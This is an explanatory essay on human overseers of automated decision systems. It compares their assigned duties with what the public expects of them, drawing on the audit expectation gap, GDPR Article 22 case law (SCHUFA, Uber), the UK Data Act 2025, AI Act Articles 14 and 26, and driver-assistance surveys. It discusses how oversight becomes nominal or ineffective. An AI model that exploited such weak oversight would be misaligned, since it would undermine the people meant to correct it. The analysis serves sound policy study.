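# What human overseers of AI are assigned to do and what outsiders assume they guarantee

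## Assigned duties, expected protection and the gap between them

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means assigning a person to review, supervise or override an automated system while it is in use. Welfare offices, hospitals, vehicle operators and armed forces all use some form of it. They also present it to outsiders as a reason to trust the system, since someone is there to catch its mistakes. How much trust this justifies depends on the person's actual duties, which outsiders rarely see described.

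Suppose a benefits agency uses software to decide 10,000 claims a week. The software flags 500 decisions as doubtful, and a reviewer checks each of these against the claimant's documents and corrects any errors. The other 9,500 decisions go out unread, but the agency's letters to all claimants say that a person reviews every decision. A claimant who loses a month's rent money through an error in an unflagged case will naturally assume that someone read the file and got it wrong, even though nobody read it and the reviewer may have done the job perfectly.

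The reviewer in this case is an overseer, meaning a person whom an organisation assigns to review, supervise or override an automated system in use. An overseer's assigned duties are what the employer, contract, training and tools actually give that person to do. If the contract assigns the review of decisions but the screen shows only flagged ones, the duty is to review flagged ones. Expected protection is the harm that regulators, courts or the public believe the overseer will prevent. The agency's claimants expect the reviewer to prevent every wrong decision. The expectation gap is the difference between expected protection and what the overseer delivers.

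### Four jobs with one name

Some of the gap comes from vocabulary, because people use "human oversight" and "a human in the loop" for jobs that have little in common. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) propose dropping the picture of a loop and asking whether the system's output would take effect if the person did nothing. The person is a gate if the output would not take effect, and a switch if it would but the person could still stop or change it.

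At one level on an older scale of automation, the computer carries out its suggestion if a human approves. At the next level up, the human has a limited time to veto before the computer goes ahead. On the scale, this is one more increment of machine authority, but Baum and Laux object that the human's role has changed in kind. If the human falls asleep at the desk, a computer that needs approval will wait, while one that is only subject to a veto will go ahead.

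With that question in hand, four jobs come apart.

An overseer's job may be to decide each case. A caseworker reads the file, perhaps with the software's recommendation alongside, and determines the outcome. Most people picture this job when they read that a person reviews every decision. How much protection it provides depends on how the caseworker reaches a judgment. Baum and Laux point out that two people in the same causal position can differ in whether they form a view independently of the machine or by relying on it. Their example of independence is a radiologist who receives software's flags on a mammogram but also reads the image and considers the patient's history.

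Supervising a running system is different work because the system acts by default, while the overseer watches a dashboard and steps in when something looks wrong. What the overseer can prevent depends mostly on timing. A supervisor who sees a decision before it takes effect can protect the claimant. One who reads the week's logs on Friday can change the settings for next week, but can only start a correction for a claimant affected on Tuesday. When a car brakes by itself in an emergency, a human has no time to intervene and can at best have adjusted the trigger thresholds beforehand.

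Other overseers handle only the cases that the software refers to them. The software handles a case alone unless the case falls outside its limits. The benefits reviewer has this job, and the remote assistants of driverless cars have roughly the same one. A referred case cannot proceed without the person's decision, but the person has no role in the others. The protection can therefore be no better than the software's selection of cases. If the software makes a wrong decision without flagging the case as uncertain, no overseer sees it.

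Finally, an overseer may sign off finished output, as when a manager approves a batch of decisions that software has prepared. Baum and Laux count a mandatory sign-off as a gate, however routine it is, because nothing takes effect without it. The signer has the same causal position as the caseworker, but the caseworker may spend half an hour on a file and the signer four seconds. Classifying an overseer as a gate or a switch therefore does not show how much harm that person will prevent. Baum and Laux argue that the right causal position is typically necessary for effective oversight but never sufficient. The person also needs the capacity, information and authority to use that position.

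One person can hold several of these jobs at once. Baum and Laux imagine a car that needs its user's confirmation to change lanes, picks its own route unless the user overrides it, and brakes in emergencies without asking. "A human oversees the car" is true of all three functions but means something different for each. Legal oversight duties also differ in which job they require.

### The auditor's version of the problem

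The closest well-studied precedent is the financial audit, in which an external auditor (an independent accountant) examines a company's accounts and gives an opinion on whether they present a true and fair view. Like overseers of AI, auditors check work they did not produce, cannot examine all of it, and make it more credible to people who never see the checks.

The international auditing standard on fraud, ISA 240, requires the auditor to obtain reasonable assurance that the accounts as a whole are free from material misstatement, whether from fraud or error. A misstatement is material if it is large enough to matter to someone relying on the accounts, and reasonable assurance is a high degree of confidence but not a guarantee. This assurance is especially hard to obtain for fraud, because the people who commit it falsify the documents that the auditor reads.

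Much of the public expects more of auditors. For *Closing the expectation gap in audit* (2019), the accountants' body ACCA commissioned a survey of 11,000 members of the public, 1,000 in each of 11 countries. When asked what they expected of auditors on fraud, 35% chose the most demanding answer, that auditors should always detect and report any fraud. Milder options included one limited to fraud that affects the accounts and another conceding that detection is not always possible. About 55% agreed that if auditors did their job as they should, companies would not fail. Only 34% could identify the correct description of what an auditor does, and in the United Kingdom only 25% could. ACCA represents accountants and has an interest in showing that the public misunderstands them. The fraud question is also ambiguous, since respondents may have used "expect" for either a prediction or a demand.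 Even allowing for both problems, a large minority holds auditors to a standard that the profession has never accepted.

The mismatch dates back at least to 1987, when the accountant David Tweedie remarked that the public wanted a burglar alarm against fraud, a radar station to warn of insolvency and a safety net of general reassurance (quoted in Pierce and Kilcommins, 1997, *The Impact of Undergraduate Auditing Modules on the Audit Expectations Gap*). Audits often gave no warning of insolvency. *The Impact of Audit Education on Perceptions of Deficient Auditor Performance* (Boyle and Canning, 2005) cites two British studies of failed companies from the 1980s. In one, auditors had qualified their opinion, the formal way of signalling a problem, before fewer than half of the failures, and in the other before 20%. It is harsh to judge auditors by these figures, because a company can fail for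 reasons that no audit examines, such as a bad business model. But the figures show how far audit reports fell short of the early warning that investors expected.

Carl Liggio, general counsel of the accounting firm Arthur Young, named the expectation gap in 1974 and defined it as the difference between the performance accountants envisage and the performance users of accounts envisage. On that definition, the gap is a disagreement about what the job is. Brenda Porter, a New Zealand accounting researcher, thought this too narrow because it leaves out auditors who fail to carry out a clear duty. In 1993 Porter proposed measuring the gap between what society expects of auditors and how society thinks they perform, and dividing it at two points.

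The gap between what society expects of auditors and what they do has three parts. Unreasonable expectations exceed what one can reasonably expect of auditors. Deficient standards are duties that would be reasonable to require but that law and professional standards do not impose. Deficient performance is auditors' failure to carry out their existing duties properly. When these terms are applied to AI, unreasonable expectations are expectations of protection that no affordable or feasible duty could provide, while the other two terms keep their meaning.

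Porter (1990), in *The audit expectation-performance gap and the role of external auditors in society*, the doctoral thesis behind the later article, sets two conditions for what can "reasonably" be expected of auditors. A duty must be compatible with the auditor's role in society, and its benefits must justify its cost. The second condition is hard to apply because nobody has run a formal cost-benefit analysis of each thing an auditor might do. As a proxy, researchers who use Porter's scheme ask two groups for their views. One is company officers, who know what audits cost and would rather limit them. The other is investors, creditors and others who benefit from audits and would rather extend them. The researchers count a duty as reasonable if both groups on balance favour it.

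The division also separates not knowing what a job involves from expecting too much of it. Pierce and Kilcommins recount that a Canadian professional body found in 1988 that the public knew very little about what auditors did, but that most of what it expected of them was reasonable and achievable. The benefits claimants could be in the same position. The agency misled them about what the reviewer does, but they may still be right about what a reviewer ought to do.

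### How large each part is

Porter tested the scheme with a mail survey in New Zealand in 1989. The respondents were what role theory calls "role senders", people who have an identifiable relationship with auditors and whose expectations help shape the auditors' role. Porter asked them about auditors' duties, professional standing and function in society. According to Pierce and Kilcommins, half of the resulting gap came from deficient standards, about a third from unreasonable expectations and the remaining sixth from deficient performance.

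Later surveys have found quite different proportions. Porter and Gowthorpe published British figures in 2001. For *Whether the audit expectation-performance gap is expanding amid changes in audit landscape?*, Kumari and Ajward collected 1,025 usable questionnaires in Sri Lanka from auditors, company officers, regulators, shareholders, creditors, students and the general public. They used an updated list of 49 possible duties.

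| Survey | Figures reported by | Unreasonable expectations | Deficient standards | Deficient performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand, 1989 | Pierce and Kilcommins | 34% | 50% | 16% |
| United Kingdom, published 2001 | Boyle and Canning | 50% | 42% | 8% |
| Sri Lanka, published 2023 | Kumari and Ajward | 19% | 56% | 25% |

People can cite Britain to argue that the public is the problem, or Sri Lanka to argue the opposite. But in all three cases, duties that could reasonably be required but are not make up between two-fifths and three-fifths of the gap.

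These percentages are easy to over-read, as the arithmetic published in the Sri Lankan study shows. For each duty, Kumari and Ajward took the percentage of respondents outside the profession whose expectation auditors were failing to meet. The figure was 66% for reviewing and reporting on a company's internal controls, which auditors in Sri Lanka are not required to do. They then added up the percentages within each part of the gap. Fifteen duties under deficient standards came to 898 points, ten under deficient performance to 413, and eight under unreasonable expectations to 306. Deficient standards therefore account for 898 of the 1,617 points, or 56%.

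The measure adds up dissatisfaction with each listed duty, so it depends on how many duties of each kind the researchers listed. It does not measure money lost or frauds missed. If Kumari and Ajward had listed eight missing duties instead of fifteen, the middle share would have dropped to about 40% with no change in anyone's opinion. The line between reasonable and unreasonable duties is also uncertain. Six of the fourteen duties they had classed in advance as unreasonable passed their own cost-benefit test, and the final tally leaves those six out of the gap entirely. Counting them under deficient standards, as the test implies, would raise that share further.

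The eight duties that stayed on the unreasonable list include guaranteeing that the accounts are correct, guaranteeing that the company is solvent, detecting every fraud and verifying every transaction. The last of these is very close to what the benefits agency told its claimants.

### The division at work

Errors are a better unit for measuring an AI overseer's work. Suppose the benefits software makes 400 wrong decisions a week out of 10,000. The public has read the letters and expects the agency to catch all 400. Suppose also that the agency could afford to have a reviewer check every flagged decision and every decision that stops or cuts a payment, which would cover 300 of the errors. It has assigned the reviewer only the flagged decisions, which include 200 of the errors, and the reviewer catches 120 of those.

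The gap is 400 minus 120, or 280 errors a week. Write E for the errors the public expects the reviewer to catch, R for those that a reasonable duty would put before a reviewer, A for those that the assigned duty does put there, and P for those the reviewer catches. Then

E − P = (E − R) + (R − A) + (A − P)

280 = 100 + 100 + 80

A hundred errors fall under unreasonable expectations, because no duty the agency could afford would have put them in front of a person. Another hundred fall under deficient standards, because the agency could have assigned the wider duty but chose the narrower one. The last 80 appeared on the reviewer's screen and went out uncorrected, so they look like deficient performance.

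Whether the 80 missed errors count as the reviewer's failures depends on the duty. They do if the duty was to catch every error on the screen, but few duties are written that way. A duty of reasonable care requires what a competent and attentive person would achieve with the same files, time and tools, and such a person misses some errors. Suppose a careful reviewer in these conditions would catch three errors in four. Properly performed, the assigned duty would then catch 150 errors and the wider duty 225. The 280 uncaught errors now divide into 175 that it was unreasonable to expect a reviewer to catch, 75 that only the wider duty would have caught, and 30 that the reviewer should have caught. The reviewer's share falls from 80 to 30, and unreasonable expectation now accounts for most of the gap because it includes the expectation that a reviewer never misses an error.

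That second division depends mostly on the three-in-four figure, which is an assumption. Someone has to measure how many errors careful people catch under the conditions of the actual job. Those conditions can also change. If ten more minutes per file would raise the catch rate to nine in ten, and the agency could pay for the extra time, then some of the 175 belongs under deficient standards. The example also considers only whether reviewers catch errors, and leaves out the harm they do when they overturn correct decisions.

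### Where the comparison with auditors gives out

Porter measured performance as others perceived it, and people can think badly of auditors for reasons that have little to do with their work. In Kumari and Ajward's Sri Lankan study, respondents outside the profession judged auditors' performance substandard on ten of their twenty existing duties, while auditors judged it substandard on none. Part of that difference is surely the auditors' self-regard. But when Kumari and Ajward counted the outsiders who were dissatisfied with a duty, they added those who answered "can't judge" to those who answered "poorly", so the count includes some people who simply didn't know. Boyle and Canning, surveying Irish accounting students, found that those with the most training in audit were also the most sceptical of auditors' performance, though the same two lecturers had taught them all and may have passed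 on their own doubts. Perceived performance can evidently fall even when auditors' work hasn't changed. With an overseer of AI one can, at least in principle, plant known errors and count how many the person catches, so the gap as defined here is measured against what the overseer delivers, not the overseer's reputation.

The other difference is that an auditor's existing duties are set out in statutes and published standards, and inspectors from audit regulators open finished files to check whether the auditor met them. The lower cut in Porter's scheme is therefore a matter of record. Most overseers of AI have no professional standard of this kind. Their duties are spread across a contract, a training session, a software screen and a weekly target, which may conflict. Researchers on work call the resulting lack of clear information role ambiguity, and it leaves A without a settled value.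 If the reviewer's only instruction is "review decisions", the reviewer can accept responsibility for the 200 errors that appeared on the screen and admit to missing 80. The agency can reply that the duty covered all 10,000 decisions and hold the reviewer responsible for all 280.

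## What laws and courts expect of a human reviewer

A statute could settle the dispute between the agency and its reviewer by stating what a reviewer must do. European and British provisions on human review have different aims. The older ones concern whether a person takes part in a decision at all, while the EU's AI Act concerns whether people can supervise a system in use. All of them place duties on organisations, and none sets a number or share of errors that the reviewer must catch.

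### A person in the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The Regulation's examples include the automatic refusal of an online credit application. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) treated this right as a prohibition that applies even if the person never invokes it. An organisation may take such a decision only if a contract with the person makes it necessary, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Safeguards must then include at least the person's right to obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

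Article 22 does not cover a decision that a human takes part in. For the decisions it does cover, one safeguard is that a human can intervene afterwards. The article sets no standard of accuracy for the human in either case, so a claimant who asks for human intervention can expect a review, but the reviewer may repeat the mistake.

At the benefits agency, nobody reads 9,500 of the 10,000 weekly decisions, so Article 22 covers those claimants and they can demand human intervention. The 500 whose files go to the reviewer can't demand it under Article 22, because a person has already taken part, though other law, such as an ordinary right of appeal, may give them the same thing. Adding a reviewer therefore frees an agency from both Article 22's prohibition and its safeguards, which gives the agency a reason to add one whether or not the reviewer does any good.

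### Two courts look past the formal role

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gives banks and other businesses scores that estimate how likely each consumer is to repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA had passed on negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that its customers made the actual decisions. When Hesse's data protection commissioner declined to intervene, OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the CJEU. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), this was the Court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22.

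The CJEU held that producing a consumer's score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. On SCHUFA's view, the score was only preparation and the lender alone made the decision. The CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refuse the loan in almost all cases when a consumer's score is too low. The judges also noted that SCHUFA's reading would leave a gap, because SCHUFA would not have to explain a score if it had decided nothing, and the bank could not explain it because it generally lacks the information.

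The Court relied on outcomes and did not ask what any loan officer had done with a file. Outcomes are an imperfect guide to how people judge, because if low scores predicted default very reliably, a careful officer who read every application might also refuse almost everyone with a low score. So the ruling does not establish that the banks' staff were idle, but it does establish that a company cannot escape Article 22 merely by leaving the last step to somebody else. The Court gave no threshold for how strongly that other party must rely on the score.

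According to the law firm Michalsons, the CJEU sent the case back to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether a German exemption allows the scoring, so the scoring did not immediately become unlawful. The court had already expressed serious doubts about the exemption, because the German statute regulates the use of scores but not their calculation.

Eight months before SCHUFA, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal dealt with a case involving Uber, which did employ reviewers. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, which cut off their income from the app. According to WageIndicator's April 2023 summary of the case, nobody at Uber had spoken to the drivers or heard their side. The drivers asked Uber for their personal data and for information about how it had reached the decisions.

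The reviewers mattered to this request because of an unsettled point in the GDPR, which requires organisations to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. Metikoš (2023), a legal researcher in Amsterdam, notes that academics have long disputed whether this right covers all automated decisions or only those under Article 22. On the narrower reading, a company that can show real human involvement does not owe the explanation.

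Uber argued that people on its risk team in Krakow had investigated every case by hand after receiving a signal of possible fraud. WageIndicator reports that the court found Uber had not shown the team's work to be much more than a symbolic act. It could find no examples or figures showing that the team had contacted drivers after a first warning and a temporary block, and then used those conversations to decide whether to make the block permanent. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*, a summary by an EU agency, describes this as the court rejecting Uber's attempt to rely on a "human in the loop".

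Three of the four drivers won access to information that would let them check whether Uber's data about them were accurate and lawfully used. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's note on the case, the court held that Uber had wrongly refused these three drivers' requests, while the fourth had not shown enough. Trade secrets did not justify a complete refusal. The court considered whether Uber could prove that the Krakow team had done anything substantial, and Uber could not. It did not measure how often the team caught a false fraud alert. A reviewer might conceivably do careful work from trip records without calling a driver, but then the company should be able to produce some trace of that work.

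The court also ruled on Ola, another ride-hailing company, on the same day. According to WageIndicator, the information Ola's drivers wanted to see included the "fraud probability score" and "earning profile" the company kept on them and the way it allocated rides. IViR's *Platform worker rights after the Amsterdam Court's Uber & Ola rulings*, an announcement by the University of Amsterdam's information law institute, reports that in the two rulings the court recognised the drivers' right to their personal data, including meaningful information about the logic of the systems the platforms used for matching, fraud detection and pricing.

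In October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court found that Uber had failed to comply with the appeal ruling in the case of two drivers, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties* by the drivers' union ADCU. A press report carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Uber fined €584,000 for lack of transparency in automated firing*, adds that a further €4,000 accrued for each day of delay. Uber still argued that human teams had reviewed the decisions, although the appeal court had called such reviews symbolic six months earlier. The argument over Article 22 has since moved to decisions with no human reviewer. In a 2026 collective action, the foundation WIE International claims that Uber breaches the article's prohibition by setting drivers' pay and allocating rides without human intervention.

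### Britain puts "meaningful" into the statute

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has now rewritten its version of Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. A company in Uber's position therefore could not rely only on an employee having looked at the case.

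Parliament made it harder for an organisation to pretend that a person took part in a decision, but it also reduced the consequences of failing the test. Erskine-Fox, a lawyer writing in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes a move from a ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards. The main provisions took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. An organisation may now let software alone make significant decisions in most cases, provided that it informs the people affected and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive information such as health data, which require either explicit consent or a combination of legal grounds that includes a substantial public interest.

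The Act does not define "meaningful". *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report from the London Office of Technology and Innovation, advises that review should be prompt, competent and "meaningful", not a mere formality. This helps only partly, because it relies on the same undefined word. On 31 March 2026, the data protection regulator opened a consultation on new guidance. The Act also lets ministers make regulations specifying whether a described form of involvement counts as meaningful in particular kinds of case. Parliament must approve these regulations, but the power does not require evidence that the approved form of review catches errors.

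Under the Act, a decision by the intelligence services is entirely automated only if the process includes no "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". A decision therefore falls outside that category if an officer could have intervened, even if the officer never looked at it. For the police, the ordinary test of meaningful involvement applies, but a force may withhold the usual safeguards when necessary, for example to avoid prejudicing an investigation. It must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. The person affected may know nothing about any of this and so be unable to point out a mistake, in which case most of the protection depends on the officer who reconsiders the decision.

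### The AI Act and the capacity to oversee

The EU's AI Act regulates human oversight through rules on design and staffing. It divides responsibility between the provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, who uses it. Its oversight rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which include software for hiring, credit scoring, education and the courts, as well as AI in certain regulated products.

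The current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. The design must enable the people assigned to this work to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system safely. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", and the measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting.

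Most of these requirements describe what a person must be *able* to do. A provider can supply a clear override button and good instructions, and the person may still press the wrong button or none at all. Under Article 14, oversight aims to "prevent or minimise" risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, but the article does not guarantee that anyone will catch a given error or any particular share of errors.

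The only kind of high-risk system that requires a specific human act in every case is one that identifies people remotely by their biometric features, for instance by matching a face on camera to a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Even this rule sets no standard for how accurate those people must be. EU or national law can waive the rule where lawmakers consider it disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, fields in which a false match can do a great deal of harm.

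The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may create certain risks. An employer who assigned oversight to an untrained temp with no power to change a decision would breach these duties.

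Article 26 sets no rule for how many cases one person may oversee, how long each should take or which ones the person must see. "Necessary support" might well include enough time, but the same article leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources when carrying out the provider's oversight measures. If the benefits software counts as high-risk, its provider and the agency will decide between them how many of the 400 weekly errors reach the reviewer. The agency must then tell claimants that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them, but Article 26 does not require it to tell them what the reviewer does.

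Regulators also have difficulty checking compliance. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, argues that Article 14 requires a capability that nobody can see in the system's output. A regulator can see that the deployer assigned a reviewer and provided training, but Bauer considers this a poor proxy. Bauer runs a compliance advisory firm and so has a commercial interest in compliance being hard to check. The argument also goes a little too far, since a regulator could test the reviewer with planted errors. But Articles 14 and 26 do not require such a test, and without one the paperwork is easier to inspect than the reviewer's ability.

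None of these duties applies yet. Those for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a week before that date an amending law postponed them (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The text published by the Council of the EU (2026) gives the new timetable.

| High-risk systems | When Articles 14 and 26 apply |
|---|---|
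| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under the safety laws listed in Annex I | From 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market or in use before the relevant date | Only once their design changes significantly |
| Systems intended for use by public authorities, including older ones | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The rule for older systems could matter more than the postponement. A private lender that starts using a scoring system in November 2027 and never significantly changes the design may stay outside the oversight duties indefinitely. A benefits agency in the same position would have until August 2030 to comply. Until then, a European claimant who wants to challenge a nominal reviewer has to rely mainly on the GDPR and national law.

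### Present but ineffective, effective but absent

Article 22 of the GDPR and Article 14 of the AI Act put the human reviewer in different positions. Baum and Laux distinguish gates, people whose action a decision requires, from switches, people who can only stop or change it. They argue that the wording of Article 22 calls for a gate, meaning that some human contribution has to come before the decision. Article 14 calls for a competent person in the switch position. In their summary, Article 22 is about whether a human was present in the decision chain, while Article 14 is about whether a human was effective as an overseer.

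A system can therefore satisfy one rule and fail the other. Suppose a manager with no training and no real power to disagree approves 900 automated rejections of job applicants, at four seconds each. On a literal reading of Article 22, the decisions are not solely automated, because none took effect without the manager. But the employer breaches the staffing duty in the AI Act. Now suppose software suspends customers' bank accounts by itself, while a well-trained team watches a live display and can reverse any suspension within minutes. That team may satisfy the AI Act. But Article 22 applies to any suspension that affects a customer significantly enough, because no person takes part in the individual suspensions. Baum and Laux think the second arrangement may well protect people better than the first.

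The Uber ruling has weakened half of this contrast. If a court demands more than a symbolic act, the manager with the 900 rejections probably fails Article 22 too, and Baum and Laux carefully base their argument on how the article reads at first sight. The other half still holds, because a supervisor who watches from outside does not take part in each decision, however strictly judges read "meaningful".

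Their account of Article 14 also needs qualifying, because the article requires only that people *can* effectively oversee the system, not that they do. If the manager had good training, full authority and a well-designed screen but still approved everything unread, the provider would have met its design duty and the employer might have met most of its staffing duty. Baum and Laux concede that there is no agreed measure of "safe enough" from which to set a threshold for effective oversight.

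The person who makes the decision is often also the only available overseer. Article 14 warns about automation bias, particularly in systems that supply recommendations for people to decide on. Baum and Laux see a conflict between the two roles, because someone whose work keeps the process moving is badly placed to view it critically from outside. A separate person who reviews patterns across many decisions could provide some of that outside view, but too late to help the first people affected.

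### False assurance, or at least someone with authority?

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, has made the best-known case against relying on rules of this kind. For *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), he collected 41 documents from around the world. Twenty-three were laws or bills, eight were policy guidance, and ten were manuals, policies and court rulings on American risk-scoring tools in criminal justice and child welfare. He found them through searches, academic literature and news stories, so the counts are a better guide to the range of approaches than to how common each is.

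Twenty of the documents restrict solely automated decisions, mostly on the GDPR's model. Fourteen stress human discretion. For example, when Allegheny County in Pennsylvania defends a tool that scores reports of child neglect, it points out that supervisors have "full discretion" over which reports to investigate. The remaining seven require "meaningful" human input.

Green first objects that none of these approaches protects people as claimed. Adding a nominal reviewer is enough to get around a ban on solely automated decisions, at least by the letter of the law. Such a ban also doesn't affect the many controversial systems in which a person already made the final decision. A right to human intervention applies after the harm has happened, and it helps only people who know about the right and have the means to use it. As for discretion, Green reviews experiments and field studies in which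 people often accepted wrong outputs and overrode correct ones.

The documents that call for meaningful input do not define it. Green identifies three components in them, which are the power to disagree with the software, an understanding of how it works, and attention to all the relevant information. Judges already have the power to disagree, and they often use it in ways that make decisions harsher. Explaining a system's output can increase people's trust in it even when the output is wrong. Automation bias persists after training and explicit instructions to check.

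The second objection is that ineffective review makes matters worse, because it calms people who would otherwise object. Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that estimates a defendant's risk of rearrest, at sentencing. To address doubts about the program's accuracy and fairness, the court required a written list of concerns to accompany each score and relied on judges' discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial court would have imposed the same one without the scores. Green thinks this reasoning is inconsistent. There is no reason to use the scores if they may inform only sentences that a judge would have imposed anyway, but if they are supposed to improve sentencing, they must change some sentences, and the doubts about accuracy still apply.

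Ineffective review also gives the people who chose the system somebody else to blame. After police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the three companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators. The chief called their work "sloppy", and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Green accepts that the investigators could have been more thorough. But the department's leaders and the companies had put the system into use, and the chief admitted that it was wrong 96% of the time.

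Instead of such rules, Green proposes requiring an agency to justify a system in writing, with evidence that the proposed human review works. The agency could use the system only after the justification had been publicly reviewed and approved.

An overseer who notices an error can correct it only if someone has given them the power to do so. Article 14 of the AI Act requires a way to override and stop the system, and Article 26 requires that the overseer have the authority to use it. Without such rules, an employer could lawfully hire people to watch a system and forbid them to intervene. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe human oversight as a pillar of AI safety and accountability. In their framework, an overseer needs both the understanding to recognise when to act and the control to do so. The AI Act also identifies organisations that are responsible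 for the oversight and must keep logs that an investigator could use to reconstruct what happened.

The Uber case gives the reply some practical support. The drivers used a rule from the group that Green considers the flimsiest to force a large company to prove what its reviewers had done. Green could fairly cite the same case, because Uber defended itself with review that the court judged to be symbolic, and the drivers received information only after losing their work and going to court. Gaube and colleagues themselves warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

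Green and the defenders of human review disagree partly because they compare it with different things. Green compares it with the protection that policymakers advertise, and finds that it falls short. The defenders compare it with the same system running when nobody has the authority to stop it. Review could offer less protection than advertised and still be better than that. But if people mostly override correct outputs, as Green thinks the evidence suggests, some systems would make fewer errors without a reviewer. Green does not recommend removing reviewers, and says that how far better design could improve human review is an open empirical question.

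The claim about false assurance is harder to establish than the claim about poor performance. Green has good examples of officials who cited human review when defending a questionable tool, but an agency short of money might have bought the tool even without a review requirement. To show that the requirement led agencies to adopt the tool, Green would need to compare agencies that had the requirement with similar agencies that did not, which the survey does not attempt.

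The AI Act handles blame better than many of the documents Green surveyed, because Articles 14 and 26 place oversight duties on providers and deployers rather than on the overseer personally. An employer can still discipline a reviewer under the employment contract, which the employer usually wrote. If the benefits agency's contract contains only the words "review decisions", Article 26 will make the agency responsible for the reviewer's training, authority and support, but will not require it to write down which errors the reviewer should catch.

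## What the public believes and whom it blames

A claimant who reads in a decision letter that a person reviews every decision has to guess what that person does, because Article 26 of the AI Act, even once it applies, will not require the agency to explain. Researchers have rarely studied these guesses. They have more often studied whether people trust human or automated decisions more, and whom people blame when something goes wrong. Findings on one of these matters do not carry over to the others. For example, a claimant may trust the letter without knowing what the reviewer does, or may know exactly what the reviewer does and still blame them for an error that never appeared on their screen.

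### What people think the job is

The best evidence on public beliefs comes from cars, where ordinary owners are the overseers. Many new cars can steer within a lane and keep their distance from the car ahead at the same time, which engineers call Level 2 automation. The driver must watch the road at all times and take over when the system fails to respond. In Baum and Laux's terms, the driver is a switch because the car keeps going if the driver does nothing.

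The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, surveyed about 600 regular users of one of three Level 2 systems, none of which could safely replace the driver. Its 2022 report, *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving*, found that 53% of Cadillac Super Cruise users were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving, as were 42% of Tesla Autopilot users and 12% of Nissan ProPILOT Assist users.

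The differences between brands suggest that drivers get their idea of the job partly from the manufacturer. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel for long stretches, and its television commercials showed them clapping along to a song. IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* describes a survey that asked more than 2,000 drivers about the names of five Level 2 systems. "Autopilot" stood out for leading drivers to think they could turn their attention elsewhere. But the owners of the three brands also differed in age and sex, so the survey of owners cannot separate the effect of design and marketing from the effect of who buys which car.

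Drivers can also be comfortable doing something they know the rules forbid. Around 40% of the Autopilot and Super Cruise users said their system had at some point switched off and would not restart, which both systems do as a last resort when a driver keeps ignoring warnings. Some of these users had mistaken a brief suspension for a lockout. Others had presumably understood the warnings and carried on anyway.

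Mason, Reyes and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptions of and Experiences with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, tested knowledge more directly. They asked 3,466 American drivers, about two-thirds of whom had bought a fairly recent car with some form of driver assistance, to judge statements about two technologies as true or false. Sixteen statements covered adaptive cruise control, which manages speed and following distance, and 12 covered lane centring. Buyers of new and used cars alike got roughly two-thirds right. Guessing would get half right on average, so someone who knew only 30% of the answers and guessed the rest would average 65%.

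The buyers' average confidence in their answers was close to their average score, so as a group they were not wildly overconfident. Fewer than one in six recalled the seller telling them what the systems needed to operate or when they might not work as expected. Most who tried to learn about their cruise control drove with it or consulted the manual. A seller could have cleared up some of this confusion in a few minutes.

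Complete misconceptions are less common. In a survey by the motoring organisation AAA, reported by the trade magazine Automotive Fleet, nearly one in ten drivers thought they could buy a car that drives itself while they sleep, when no such car was on sale. Many drivers also appear to prefer features that require them to stay engaged, according to IIHS's *Consumers want safeguards with partial automation*.

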